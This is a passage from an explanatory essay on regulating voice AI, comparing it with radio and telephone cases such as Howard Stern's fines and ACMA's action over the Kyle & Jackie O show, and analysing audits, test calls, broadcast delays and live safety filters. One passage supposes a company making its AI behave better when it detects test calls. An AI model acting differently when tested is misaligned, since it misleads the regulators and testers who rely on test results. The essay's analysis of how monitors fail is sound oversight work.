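It is less clear whether the Act covers a call in which a criminal speaks into a microphone while software changes the sound into someone else's voice. The result is fake, but a person is speaking the words, so the FCC's main reason doesn't fit. A judge could still decide that the voice reaching the listener is artificial. That seems the better reading, since the Act refers to the voice and not to who composed the message.

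The rule for home telephone lines gives defendants another argument because it forbids using an artificial voice "to deliver a message" without consent. A company might claim that its AI was holding a conversation and not delivering a message. Accepting that claim would be strange, because a machine that keeps a person talking intrudes more than one that plays a recording. The rule for mobile phones does not contain these words, so the argument would matter only for home lines.

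*McLaughlin* can also help the people who receive calls. The chiropractic practice in that case had received unwanted advertisements, and the FCC's interpretation stood in the way of its claim. If a future FCC decided that the most humanlike voices were not artificial, a judge would be free to disagree. But companies that want to obey the law are now less certain what it requires. In August 2024 the FCC proposed further requirements for AI-generated calls, as National Law Review (2024) reported, and any resulting rules will be open to the same challenges.

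### Called, recorded and imitated

False voices deceived both the hospital staff and the New Hampshire voters, but the laws that applied protected different things. A person can agree to receive a call, to have it recorded, or to have their voice imitated without agreeing to the other two.

The 1991 Act requires callers to have the consent of the person they call before using an artificial voice, because artificial voices let one caller disturb thousands of people cheaply. A human caller mostly doesn't need consent, and the hospital could hardly have objected to a stranger ringing its public number. If 2Day FM had used a voice AI to ring every hospital in London, the number of calls would have been a problem even if none of them had fooled anyone.

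At least in New South Wales, everyone in a conversation must consent to its being recorded, and 2Day FM's licence was at risk because the station had not obtained this consent. The New Hampshire calls raised no such issue because they played a message without recording the voters' answers. A conversational AI differs from both cases because it has to process what the other person says to reply, and its operator may keep the audio. A patient who has agreed to a reminder call from a clinic's AI has not necessarily agreed to let the operator store her account of her symptoms.

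Consent to imitate a voice has to come from the person whose voice it is, but neither ACMA nor the FCC acted on behalf of the Queen or Biden. American law on voice imitation mostly comes from disputes about money and fame. After the singer Bette Midler refused to take part in a Ford commercial, the company's advertising agency hired someone to imitate her, and in 1988 a federal appeals court allowed her to sue Ford. The court limited its decision to deliberate imitation of a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product, so the ruling would not help a teenager whose voice a criminal had copied from a video.

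In 2024, Tennessee extended its protection to everyone's voice, including simulations of it. People can sue the person who makes a clone and also companies that provide software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. A general voice-cloning service could argue that this is not its main purpose because most of its customers have permission.

A New York case shows how agreeing to be recorded can lead to being imitated. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings to people who said they wanted them for research or for testing radio scripts. The actors later found that the AI company Lovo was offering clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge rejected their trademark claims but allowed claims under New York's privacy and consumer laws to continue. The actors had made the recordings willingly and been paid for them, but this did not settle whether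 anyone could use them to generate new speech.

Recordings used to be dangerous mainly because of what people said in them. The women at the hospital suffered because listeners heard their actual words. Now someone can use a harmless recording to fake statements in the speaker's voice. Anyone who asks permission to record a call should therefore have to ask separately before using the recording to create a voice, and a general notice about "training and quality" should not be enough.

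A stricter law on imitation would need exceptions. Impressionists copy politicians' voices without permission, and most people would want them to continue. Listeners to a comedy programme know that the Queen isn't speaking. 2Day FM's audience also knew, but the women on the telephone did not, and in New Hampshire the voters were both the audience and the people deceived. A rule based on whether the person relying on the voice knew it was false would make more sense than a ban on every imitation.

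### When nobody can find the caller

Kramer was fairly easy to catch because he used a commercial calling firm, sent his instructions by email and had his father pay an acquaintance who later talked to the press. Someone trying to steal money will usually be more careful.

In a statement attached to the ruling on artificial voices, FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks described parents who heard what sounded like their child saying that the child had been kidnapped. Other criminals pose as a grandchild who urgently needs money. A recorded message can start such a fraud, but a voice AI can also answer when a grandmother asks which hospital her grandson is in, and it can hold many of these conversations at once.

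Losses to cloned-voice calls are hard to measure. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that total covers every kind of impostor, including fake tax officials and fake technical support. Victims often can't tell whether they heard a clone, a human actor or just a bad line, and many never report the crime. Figures for cloned voices alone, including those from companies that sell protection against them, are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

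The rules on consent and disclosure do little against such a caller. A thief will not ask permission to ring, identify himself at the start of the call, wait for the grandson to approve the clone or disclose that the speaker is an AI. The rules still restrain legitimate businesses and make it easier to recognise a call that breaks them. But to stop the thief, a regulator has to find a company that he depends on and that cannot easily disappear.

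His carrier is the best candidate, since somebody has to connect the call to the telephone network. The radio station 2Day FM listened to its recording and chose to broadcast it, but few people would want a telephone company to listen to private calls and decide which voices were genuine. Lingo's duty was to know its customer and label the number honestly. Regulators can enforce that duty without judging what anyone says.

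The duty has limits. A foreign carrier may pass on calls from customers it has never checked, although American companies can refuse to carry its calls, a step the FCC threatened against Lingo. Calls made through messaging apps may bypass the telephone network. The companies that run those apps would need a similar duty to identify accounts that make suspiciously many calls, which would be harder to reconcile with users' expectations of privacy.

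A regulator could also reach the cloning service. A voice-security firm, Pindrop, identified Eleven Labs' software from the sound of the fake Biden message. A service that keeps account records could then help investigators find the customer, and it could require proof of consent before it cloned a voice. The FCC penalised neither Eleven Labs nor the magician, whose role ended before anyone placed a call. If the caller runs a downloaded model on his own computer, there may be no account to find. A regulator could still turn to banks and payment companies, because a thief needs to collect the money, but that would not have helped the voters in New Hampshire, because they lost no money.

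Organisations can also protect their staff without knowing who is calling. If the hospital had required nurses to ring back on a number it already held for the royal household, neither Greig's accent nor a perfect voice clone would have mattered. The rule would have to apply to every caller, including the Queen, so that no nurse had to decide alone at half past five in the morning whether to doubt her.

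## Repeated breaches and the slowness of enforcement

ACMA took more than two and a half years to settle the case of the hoax call, which was a single item on 2Day FM. Some programmes cause offence week after week. Howard Stern in the United States, and Kyle Sandilands and Jackie Henderson in Australia, built large audiences partly on talk that broke the decency rules, and regulators pursued the companies that broadcast them for years. The penalties came late and were small compared with the presenters' contracts. But both regulators could rely on strangers to hear the broadcasts and complain, which a regulator of voice AI mostly can't.

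### Fourteen years of fines for Howard Stern

Stern presented a morning show from New York that stations in other cities also carried. In December 1988 he broadcast a "Christmas Party" at which, among other things, a man played the piano with his penis. A New Jersey listener who had come across Stern by accident recorded the show and sent the FCC a tape. According to RCFP's *FCC upholds first fine levied against Stern* (1993), the FCC proposed a $6,000 fine in November 1990 and confirmed it in October 1993, nearly five years after the party.

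The FCC then proposed larger fines. In 1992 Al Westcott, a listener in California, sent the FCC 60 hours of recordings and a 19-page transcript. The FCC proposed to fine the owner of the Los Angeles station $105,000. It then asked Stern's employer, Infinity Broadcasting, whether its own stations had aired the same material, and proposed another $600,000. By May 1994 the FCC had proposed fines against Infinity totaling about $1.7 million.

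Infinity refused to pay. Its president, Mel Karmazin, complained that the FCC would not explain exactly what the company had done wrong, and said Infinity had spent more than $3 million on legal costs, which was more than the fines. But Infinity also wanted to buy more stations, and the FCC has to approve the transfer of a station's licence. The FCC had already been slow to approve Infinity's $110 million purchase of a Los Angeles station while it looked into further complaints about Stern. In September 1995 Infinity paid $1.715 million and the FCC dropped the cases. The company admitted no guilt, and the trade magazine Radio World notes that the payment was officially a "voluntary contribution" to the Treasury. Three weeks later Infinity announced it was buying seven more stations for $275 million.

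The Washington Times (2004) reported that Infinity had not paid an FCC fine since. Delay sometimes helped the stations. In 2000 and 2001 the FCC cancelled three proposed fines totalling $117,250 over Stern's show because the broadcasts were too old. The Center for Public Integrity's *Well Connected* (2004) counted $152,150 in proposed indecency fines across all programmes since 1990 that had lapsed under the time limit.

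The FCC became much stricter in 2004, after the singer Janet Jackson's breast was briefly exposed during the Super Bowl broadcast. In April it proposed fining Clear Channel, the largest American radio company, $495,000 for a single Stern programme that six of the company's stations had carried a year earlier. Clear Channel dropped Stern from all six. In June it paid $1.75 million to settle this and other cases. PBS (2004) compared that sum with the $116.5 million the company had earned in one quarter.

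The settlement's conditions mattered more than the money. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Cost of Indecency*, Clear Channel agreed to suspend the employees responsible for a broadcast as soon as the FCC proposed a fine, even if the FCC later decided the broadcast was not indecent. The company would delay their programmes by up to five minutes if they returned to the air, and dismiss them if the FCC finally ruled against the broadcast. Infinity's parent company, Viacom, paid $3.5 million that November and accepted slightly milder terms.

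These agreements seem to have worked. The FCC proposed no indecency fines in the first months of 2005, and the Center for Public Integrity thought the settlements were the most likely reason. The settlements also gave presenters reason to avoid lawful jokes, since nobody was sure what counted as indecent. A screenwriter and lawyer quoted in the article thought the companies had settled because they needed the government's goodwill on other matters, such as limits on how many stations they could own. If that is right, the most effective pressure on Stern's broadcasters had little to do with the size of the fines and resembled the pressure on ABC in 2026.

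In October 2004 Stern announced that he would move in 2006 to Sirius, a satellite radio service, under a five-year contract worth about $500 million. The indecency rules did not apply to Sirius. That December an FCC official explained, in a letter reported by Radio World, that subscription services lack "the indiscriminate access to children that characterizes broadcasting". The fines that the FCC had proposed over Stern's show since 1990 totalled about $2.5 million, or 0.5 per cent of the value of the Sirius contract.

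The rules partly achieved their purpose, because a child could no longer come across Stern on an ordinary radio at breakfast, while adults could subscribe to hear him. But this happened 17 years after the Christmas party, and mainly because a competitor offered him a lot of money.

### Kyle and Jackie O

Sandilands and Henderson presented *The Kyle & Jackie O Show* on the Sydney station KIIS 106.5 from 6 to 10 a.m. on weekdays, and a Melbourne station also carried it. ARN, which owned both stations, had signed the pair for ten years for a reported A$200 million.

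ACMA's *Statement of Reasons for Decision to Impose Additional Condition* (2026) records eight findings since 2020 that the Sydney licensee had broken the decency rule with this show. The first three concerned remarks about the Virgin Mary, the Paralympics and mpox. ACMA took no formal action over the first, because the station had a satisfactory record and had apologised. In 2023, after the other two, it accepted a court-enforceable two-year undertaking.

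The licensee did everything it had promised. It hired a second censor to support the first, trained the staff, commissioned an independent review and sent ACMA regular reports. But all five later breaches happened in the second year of the undertaking.

| Broadcast | Content | Finding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | Explicit talk about sex acts and a contestant's sex toys | 28 March 2025 | Nearly 10 months |
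| 14 August 2024 | Game of matching male staff to recordings of them urinating | 5 September 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
| 15 August 2024 | The same game with female staff | 5 September 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
| 4 September 2024 | A contestant's description of a sexual position | 5 September 2025 | 12 months |
| 5 December 2024 | Lewd talk about masturbation and pornography websites | 5 September 2025 | 9 months |

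ACMA found 12 breaches in 2025, including those by the Melbourne station and those in the handling of complaints, according to its *Kyle & Jackie O Show breaches decency rules* (2025). ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, said ARN appeared "unwilling or unable to rein in these presenters".

ACMA could not fine ARN for any of this because the decency rule belongs to an industry code, as a University of Technology Sydney newsletter explains (UTS, 2026). When a station breaches a code, ACMA can only accept an undertaking or add a condition to the licence. If the station breaks the condition, ACMA can order it to put matters right, and can ask a court for a financial penalty only if the station disobeys that order. ACMA can go to court in fewer steps when a station breaks an undertaking, but the 2023 undertaking required only the censors, the training and the reports, so the station could break the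 decency rule again without breaching it. By contrast, the Sydney station 2UE paid $360,000 over the presenter John Laws's failure to disclose commercial agreements, because ACMA had written the disclosure standard itself.

In March 2026, 21 months after the first broadcast in the table, ACMA added a five-year condition to the stations' licences. The condition required the stations to obey the decency rule and barred highly offensive content and "strong and explicit" sexual references from any programme with either presenter. ACMA also ordered an independent audit of how ARN controlled its output. The Sydney licensee had objected that it could not tell in advance what the ban on sexual references covered. ACMA kept the ban but removed innuendo from the definition. ACMA's *New broadcasting rules for Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees* (2026) warned that a further breach could now lead to civil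 penalties or the loss of a licence.

By then the show was off the air. On 20 February Sandilands had made offensive comments about Henderson during the programme, and she refused to keep working with him. She last broadcast that day and he last broadcast on 3 March, according to radioinfo's *ACMA imposes new broadcasting rules for Kyle Sandilands and for Jackie O*. ARN ended both ten-year contracts that month, in their second year.

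AdNews' *ARN settles with Kyle Sandilands for $12m* (2026) reports that ARN agreed in June to pay Sandilands $12.09 million. Henderson is suing for about $85 million, and a judge has postponed the trial until late April 2027, according to The Queenslander's *Jackie O's $80m legal fight with ex-boss delayed* (2026). Like Stern, Sandilands found an audience willing to pay. Oehlmann's *Kyle Sandilands left ARN six months ago* (2026) describes the show he now presents on a subscription app.

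Advertisers may have hurt ARN more than ACMA did. The company's revenue fell by 14%, to $127.9 million, in the half-year to June 2026. AdNews' *ARN revenue slides over 'brand safety' and Sandilands payout* (2026) links the fall to "brand safety concerns" about the breakfast show. Losing its best-known presenters in March probably also reduced revenue, so the whole fall shouldn't be attributed to what they said.

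A regulator of voice AI could easily repeat the mistake of 2023. A toy company could install a filter, train its engineers and file a report every six months while its panda kept telling children where to find knives. An undertaking should therefore also require a result, such as a maximum failure rate in agreed tests, so that a company that does not achieve it is in breach whatever safeguards it has added.

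Enforcement is harder to speed up fairly. Twenty-one months after a harmful conversation, a company may well have replaced the model, and a finding about the old one would do little for current users. But some of the delay protects the accused. The Sydney licensee, for example, got a vague word removed by using its right to reply. It would help to separate the correction from the penalty, so that a regulator could order a company to change a setting within days, subject to quick review by a judge, and take longer to decide whether the company deserved a fine.

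### Listeners, complaints and recordings

Although enforcement was slow, listeners gave regulators evidence. One person's transcript was enough for the 2004 case against Clear Channel. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2004), the complaint concerned two segments on a Florida station. Clear Channel replied that the station kept no recordings, so it could not "confirm with certainty" what it had aired. However, the station's producer remembered the material, and his records did not show that he had cut any of it. The company also conceded that five other stations had presumably carried the same show. The FCC counted 18 violations across the six stations.

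Other people's complaints failed for lack of evidence. Radio World's *FCC Proposes Program Recording Rules* reports that the FCC received 14,379 indecency complaints about 598 programmes between 2000 and 2002, and rejected 169 because they came without a tape, a transcript or substantial excerpts. FCC commissioner Michael Copps objected in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* that the agency should investigate complaints rather than expect citizens to prove a violation. In 2004 the FCC proposed requiring stations to keep recordings of everything they aired, perhaps for 60 to 90 days. Broadcasters called this expensive and punitive, and argued that it violated copyright law and the First Amendment, according to RCFP's *Broadcasters fight FCC plan* (2004).

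British law requires radio stations to keep recordings of their programmes for 42 days. The *Communications Act 2003* also lets Ofcom make its own recordings, but does not require it to listen to anything before broadcast. In *Retention and production of recordings* (2022), Ofcom called the duty to keep recordings "fundamental" to its work and reminded stations that they must keep what actually went out, because a file from the studio computer or a recording of the online stream may differ.

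Ofcom (2026) closed 65,968 complaints about television and radio in 2025/26. Many people complained about the same programmes, so these amounted to 8,544 cases. Ofcom completed 25 investigations in the year, about one for every 340 cases, and found 14 cases in breach. It can manage with so few investigations because the public has already picked out the few minutes of broadcasting it needs to hear.

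### Ninety-five years of talk in a day

If people held ten million five-minute conversations a day with a voice AI, that would be about 833,000 hours of sound. A radio station would have to broadcast continuously for 95 years to produce that much. More than 100,000 people would have to work eight hours every day to listen to it all.

When Westcott complained about a programme in Los Angeles, the FCC could ask whether stations in New York and Philadelphia had aired the same words. A user who reports an alarming answer from a voice AI has evidence only of that answer, and the next user may hear something different. But the same model produces both answers, so one report is a good reason to test it.

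Users of a voice AI can still complain, but it has few accidental listeners who might. In radio, the listener in New Jersey had found Stern by accident. According to Mediaweek's *ACMA rules The Kyle & Jackie O Show breached decency code*, the listener whose complaint led to a finding about the Melbourne station was sitting in a car at 6 a.m. when the show began, and doesn't sound like a fan either.

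A company may also neglect the complaints it gets. The code gives Australian stations 30 business days to answer a complaint. ACMA's *Enforcement action against Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees for complaint-handling breaches* (2026) found that the Sydney licensee had been late with six of seven complaints about the show, and the Melbourne licensee with nine of 15. In May 2026, two months after the show ended, the licensees promised to train staff and report on their procedures. If a voice AI company were as slow, a regulator that waited for it to reply first would lose weeks, so complaints about children or immediate danger should go straight to the regulator.

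Keeping recordings would be technically easy. At 24 kilobits a second, a reasonable rate for compressed speech, the ten million conversations would take up about nine terabytes a day. Keeping them for 42 days would take less than 400 terabytes, which a company that can run that many conversations can afford.

But the archive would contain 420 million private conversations. People would describe their symptoms and their marriages, and visitors who had never agreed to be recorded would be talking in the background. Criminals could steal the recordings, and police or a spouse's divorce lawyer could ask for them.

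One compromise would be to keep the audio on the user's device, or encrypt it so that the company can't play it, and delete it after 42 days unless the user complains. A complaint would have to stop the deletion at once. ACMA opened its investigation of the August 2024 guessing games in February 2025, months after a 42-day archive would have deleted the recordings. The recording should also capture the sound that came out of the speaker, for the reason Ofcom gave to stations. A user who interrupts a voice AI may never hear the end of the sentence it generated.

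This would protect users who notice that something is wrong, but it would do less for a child whose parents find out after two months, or for a user who has died and whose family doesn't have the password. In a shared home, it could also let a controlling husband play back what his wife had confided to the kitchen speaker. Separate keys for each adult would reduce that risk but make it harder for relatives to complain on someone's behalf. No retention period removes this conflict, because a longer one preserves more evidence of slow harm but also puts more private speech at risk.

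### Samples, test calls and incident reports

An auditor could instead listen to a random sample. Hearing ten thousand of the ten million conversations would take 833 hours, or a day's work for 104 people. The auditor would find a common fault, such as a contemptuous tone in one conversation in a hundred, and could estimate how widespread it was.

The sample would miss most rare faults. If the AI encouraged self-harm in one conversation in 100,000, it would do so 100 times a day, but the sample would have less than a one in ten chance of including even one such conversation. If the auditors found none, they could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 3,000 that day. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 100, they would need to listen to about 300,000 conversations, or 25,000 hours.

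Auditors could look where harm is more likely, in conversations that last for hours, involve a child's voice or continue after the user has asked the AI to stop. Software would have to select these, so the auditors would miss whatever it missed. A selected sample also can't show how common a fault is among all users, so auditors would need a random one as well. In both cases, strangers would listen to private conversations. The company could ask for permission first, but people with something painful to discuss would probably refuse more often, leaving auditors with fewer of the conversations they most need to hear.

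Test calls are the nearest equivalent to Ofcom's power to make its own recordings, and they need no recordings of users. PIRG's toy tests have shown that outsiders can test a product without the company's help. Test calls are also a good way to follow up a complaint. If a user reports that a voice AI told her to stop taking her heart medicine, testers could hold the same conversation 300 times. If the advice never recurred, they could be 95% confident that it came up in fewer than 1% of such conversations. A rate just under 1% would still be too high for heart medicine, so they might want to make several thousand calls, which software could place.

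Testers find only the faults they look for. A companion chatbot that has stored six months of a lonely user's confidences may treat her differently from a tester with a new account, and regulators cannot easily reproduce that history. A company might also recognise the test calls and make the AI behave better during them, much as Volkswagen's software cut its diesel cars' emissions when it detected a test. Testers should therefore use ordinary accounts and devices, and repeat the calls after every major update, because the results apply only to the version they tested.

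Incident reports could reveal some of the problems that samples and test calls miss. The law could require a company to tell the regulator promptly when it learns that a conversation may have contributed to a death, a serious injury or the sexual exploitation of a child, and to preserve any audio that still exists. A single report might reveal a fault too rare for a sample of practical size to catch, and a regulator receiving reports from several companies could notice a fault they share.

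But a company can report only what it knows. If an elderly man skips his insulin because a voice assistant gave him bad advice, the hospital may treat him without asking about the assistant. And if every report brought a fine, companies would have a reason not to look for incidents. A regulator could treat prompt reports more leniently and reserve its heaviest penalties for incidents that a company hid or avoided finding out about. It should also take reports directly from doctors, teachers and relatives, who may notice the harm before the company does.

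## Stopping speech while it is being spoken

Samples, test calls and incident reports reveal harmful speech only after somebody has heard it. Since the 1950s, radio stations have also been able to stop such speech before it airs, by delaying live programmes several seconds so that a producer can cut it. A conversation can't be delayed that long, but a voice AI can generate speech faster than it plays it, which can give a filter time to stop harmful speech before it is played. The filter still has to recognise that speech, and it can do harm by interrupting someone needlessly.

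### The dump button

WKAP, a station in Allentown, Pennsylvania, was one of the first to use a broadcast delay, on a phone-in programme that began in 1952. American rules barred stations from broadcasting telephone calls live but let them play recordings. WKAP recorded the programme on tape and played it back from a second tape head six seconds later. The calls therefore counted as recordings, and the host had six seconds to cut an obscenity.

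Modern machines keep the sound in memory. The programme starts live and gradually falls behind as the machine lengthens the pauses in speech or plays everything slightly slowly. A machine that slows the programme by 2% needs nearly seven minutes to build up an eight-second delay. Telos Alliance's *Basic operation*, from the manual for one such machine, describes a counter that shows how many seconds are in memory and a dump button that lights up once there is enough sound to cut smoothly. On a rival machine, the button normally stays dark until the delay exceeds a "safe time" of several seconds, according to Eventide's *BD600 Broadcast Profanity Delay Operator's Manual*.

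With an eight-second delay, a producer has eight seconds to hear a caller swear, decide and press the button. The machine then deletes the stored sound, including the swear word, and switches to live sound from the studio. Listeners notice a small jump at most. But the delay is now gone, so if the caller immediately swears again, the second word goes out. A longer delay solves this. Eventide's *BD600 Broadcast Delay* advertises up to 80 seconds, of which a producer can remove up to ten at a time. Radio World described another machine that covers the gap with a recorded jingle as long as the delay.

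The button works well against a single swear word, because a producer recognises it at once and loses nothing by removing it. An argument that gradually gets nastier is harder to stop, because there is no obvious moment to cut it off and it may also be entertaining. Talksport's producers never pressed the button during Jon Gaunt's interview. The station had also relied on the button for an earlier phone-in, *The Human Zoo*, which put callers on air without screening them. On the Sunday after the Queen Mother died in March 2002, the comments of a caller who claimed to be a republican were broadcast anyway, and the presenter, Tommy Boyd, lost his job the following month.

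Extra time and staff don't help if the people in charge want to broadcast the material. 2Day FM had more than four hours to reconsider its hoax call before broadcasting it, and the Sydney station that carried Kyle Sandilands hired a second censor before its last five breaches.

### How long people wait for an answer

Listeners don't notice a broadcast delay because the host, guests and callers talk to one another without it, and only the audience hears the programme late. The person listening to a voice AI is also the one talking to it, so they would notice a delay as a longer wait for an answer.

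People leave little time between turns in conversation. In a 2009 study, the linguist Tanya Stivers and her colleagues measured how quickly speakers of ten languages answer yes-or-no questions. The average gap was about a fifth of a second, and even the slowest group, the Danes, averaged less than half a second. Preparing to say a single word takes longer than that, so people must start planning their answer before the question ends.

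A seven-second delay would be 35 times the average gap between turns in conversation, and over 20 exchanges it would add more than two minutes of silence. It would also change how users interpreted the answers. In a 2006 study by the communication researcher Felicia Roberts and her colleagues, people listened to recorded requests and thought the person agreeing sounded less willing when the pause before "yes" was longer. A user who told a companion chatbot about a miscarriage and then heard seven seconds of silence might well feel that she had said something wrong.

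Voice AI has been moving towards shorter gaps before it replies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the company's first voice system, a cascade, gave slow and stilted replies. Its successor was faster but waited for silence before answering, so it sometimes interrupted users who had only paused to think. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, listens while it speaks and says things like "mhmm" while the user is talking. It decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, which is too fast for a producer with a button to keep up with.

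### Checking ahead

A radio guest's next sentence doesn't exist until the guest says it, whereas a voice AI can generate a sentence before playing it. Suppose a man asks a voice AI whether he can take more of his sleeping tablets. The answer will last 12 seconds, and the system generates three seconds of audio every second. A filter takes a twentieth of a second to check each one-second piece.

The first piece is ready after a third of a second, and the filter finishes checking it just before 0.4 seconds, when the voice starts to speak. This is a little slower than most people would answer, but still comfortable. From then on, the filter gets further ahead of the voice.

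| Seconds since the question | Seconds of audio generated | Seconds checked | Seconds the man has heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 3.6 |

After four seconds the filter is more than seven seconds ahead, about the same lead a radio producer has, and the man has not had to wait for it. If the ninth second of the answer contains an instruction to take four more tablets, the filter detects it just after the three-second mark, five seconds before he would hear it. The system can keep the sensible opening, discard everything after the end of a sentence and generate a different ending, and he may not notice the change.

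When the voice begins to speak, the filter has checked only one second of the answer, perhaps the words "Yes, you can". Whether those words are safe depends partly on the rest of the sentence, which the model has not yet produced. It also depends on the question, so the filter needs to receive the man's side of the conversation as well. Checking the whole answer first would cause four seconds of silence. In a cascade, the wait would be shorter if the filter checked only the words, because text takes less time to generate than sound.

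The filter also loses its lead when the man interrupts. If he breaks in to say that he has already taken ten tablets, the prepared speech is out of date and the system has to discard it, which leaves the filter with no lead just when the conversation has become more dangerous. Quick exchanges of a few words never build up a lead. A model that constantly adjusts to the user, as GPT-Live does, may also have less room to work ahead, since speech prepared seven seconds early can't respond to a sob five seconds later.

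Sometimes the system can gain time by talking. GPT-Live passes harder questions to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back. A company could do the same with risky questions. Saying "Let me check that for you" takes about a second and a half and gives the filter even longer than that to work, much as a broadcast machine gains time by stretching pauses.

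### Roblox and children's voice chat

Roblox is an online platform where people, many of them children, play games and talk to one another. Its voice classifier handles human speech, so it can't check words before they are spoken. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that the classifier processes sound directly, without a transcript, in clips of up to 15 seconds, long enough to fit three quarters of what users say. It scores each clip for several kinds of violation, such as bullying and profanity. The fastest version took 50 milliseconds per second of sound, so a full clip took three quarters of a second. A second model then chooses the consequence, starting with a warning and becoming stricter if the user continues.

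By then the other players have heard the insult, so the system works more like a very quick regulator than a dump button. It relies on users to behave better after a warning, and some apparently do. In the early rollout, reports of severe voice abuse fell by 15.3% and violations per minute of speech fell by 11.4%.

The third public version of the classifier came out in June 2026 and covers 30 languages. According to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), it catches 61% of violations when set to flag 1% of harmless speech by mistake. Roblox's own systems handle up to 10,000 requests a second. The model's technical notes show that detection varies widely by language. At the same rate of false alarms, the classifier catches 75.2% of violations in Polish and 67.9% in English, but only 30.2% in Arabic and 29.5% in Czech, less than half the English rate.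 Still, the first version caught only 30.9% in English.

The classifier analyses audio, but most of its training labels were based on text. Roblox had almost no labelled recordings when it started, so it transcribed users' speech automatically and used its existing text filter to label the transcripts. A sneering remark was therefore labelled harmless if its words were polite. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges that such labels miss some of the nuances of voice chat, and describes a final stage of training on human-labelled recordings.

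### GPT-Live

OpenAI can stop its model mid-sentence. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. If a check finds something that may be unsafe, the system can redirect the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation.

The card does not give the speed or error rates of these checks, so an outsider can't tell how much of a dangerous sentence a user hears before it stops, or how often the system interrupts a harmless one. OpenAI has not published how well the checks work, and the error rates Roblox has published are for a classifier that acts too late to stop speech. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, including those who only dictate to it, so even a small error rate would affect many of them.

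OpenAI published some results for the model's own answers. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for its handling of emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the previous voice model, a difference that is not statistically significant. The recordings used in this test were chosen because the previous model had handled them badly, so the scores do not show how often GPT-Live-1 fails in ordinary use. Testers also talked to GPT-Live-1 with the filters off, sometimes in childlike voices, and their early findings led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

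The model is already spreading beyond ChatGPT. *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that on 19 November 2026 OpenAI opened the next version, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers, who can build it into their own websites, apps and customer service lines. A business that uses the model this way will need to know which of the checks come with it.

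### Software that judges tone

A filter for threatening whispers or contemptuous replies has to assess how speech sounds. Developers already use audio models to grade the speech of other models, and the same models could monitor live conversations. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests whether the judgments of such models depend on anything except the words.

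The test used 189 sentences whose words gave no clue to the speaker's feelings. Software spoke each sentence with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness, and each emotion had a spoken reply to suit it. The judge heard one version and chose the better reply. Because both versions had the same words, a judge that ignored the sound would be right half the time.

The 11 models tested as judges scored between 48% and 55%. With instructions to concentrate on emotion and prosody, the best of them, Gemini-3-Pro, reached 65.3%. It scored 91.0% when it was given both versions of the sentence and had to match each to its reply. The Gemini models could evidently detect the difference between two voices but often failed to use it when given only one. GPT-4o scored only 55.9% even on the comparison.

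People found the single sentences hard too. Seven students and one of the researchers had a median score of 63% on the same task, so the best model was about as good as a typical listener. This is another reason to be careful about rules that require a particular tone. The students did much better with whole conversations in which the user became frustrated at a certain point and the right reply depended on when. Their median was 90%, while no model scored more than 54.5% unless it could compare two versions. This result is more worrying because an abusive exchange usually develops over several turns, as Gaunt's did.

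Most of the speech was synthetic, although a check with human recordings produced a similar pattern of errors. Choosing a suitable reply is also a different task from spotting a threat, and newer models may do better at both. But a company that wants to use an audio model as its dump button should first test it on the same words spoken in different tones.

The comparison result suggests that a voice AI company might improve its filter by generating the same sentence again in a neutral voice and asking the judge how the two differ. A radio producer has no neutral version of Gaunt's speech to use this way. Nobody seems to have tested this on live speech, and generating everything twice would reduce the filter's lead.

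### When most alarms are false

Even a filter that recognises harm very well will mostly raise false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter detects 95% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct.

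A rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. Roblox reported in 2025 that it had detected violations in 0.01% of everything users uploaded in one quarter, although that figure includes text, pictures and games as well as voice. In Roblox's published tests, 68.5% of the classifier's flags in English were correct, a much higher share than in the example, but the error rates imply that about 3% of the test clips contained abuse. If only one clip in 10,000 did, about 0.7% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Roblox pointed out in 2024 that false alarms are more likely in ordinary chat than in recordings that somebody has already reported.

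A low false alarm rate per clip can produce a much higher rate per conversation. A five-minute conversation contains 20 clips of 15 seconds. If each harmless clip has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless five-minute conversations will include at least one. A company that publishes an error rate should therefore give it per conversation or per hour.

Making the filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more of the harm. For half the flags in the example to be correct, with detection still at 95%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 10,500. A second check is more practical. If every flagged conversation went to another filter with the same error rates, both filters would flag about 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half the remaining flags would be correct.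 This works only if the two filters make different mistakes, and two classifiers trained on transcripts would probably misjudge the same jokes.

The second check also takes time, which is acceptable as long as the system's first response is mild. Changing the end of a sentence barely inconveniences the user, so a company can do it on weak evidence. Cutting off the call should require much stronger evidence. A radio producer has no such mild option, because the dump button removes either several seconds of speech or none.

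A filter has one advantage over Talksport's producers in that it acts whenever its score passes the limit, however entertaining the conversation is. But somebody at the company chooses the limit, and if the company earns more when people talk for longer, it has a reason to set the limit so high that the filter rarely interrupts.

### Interrupting someone in distress

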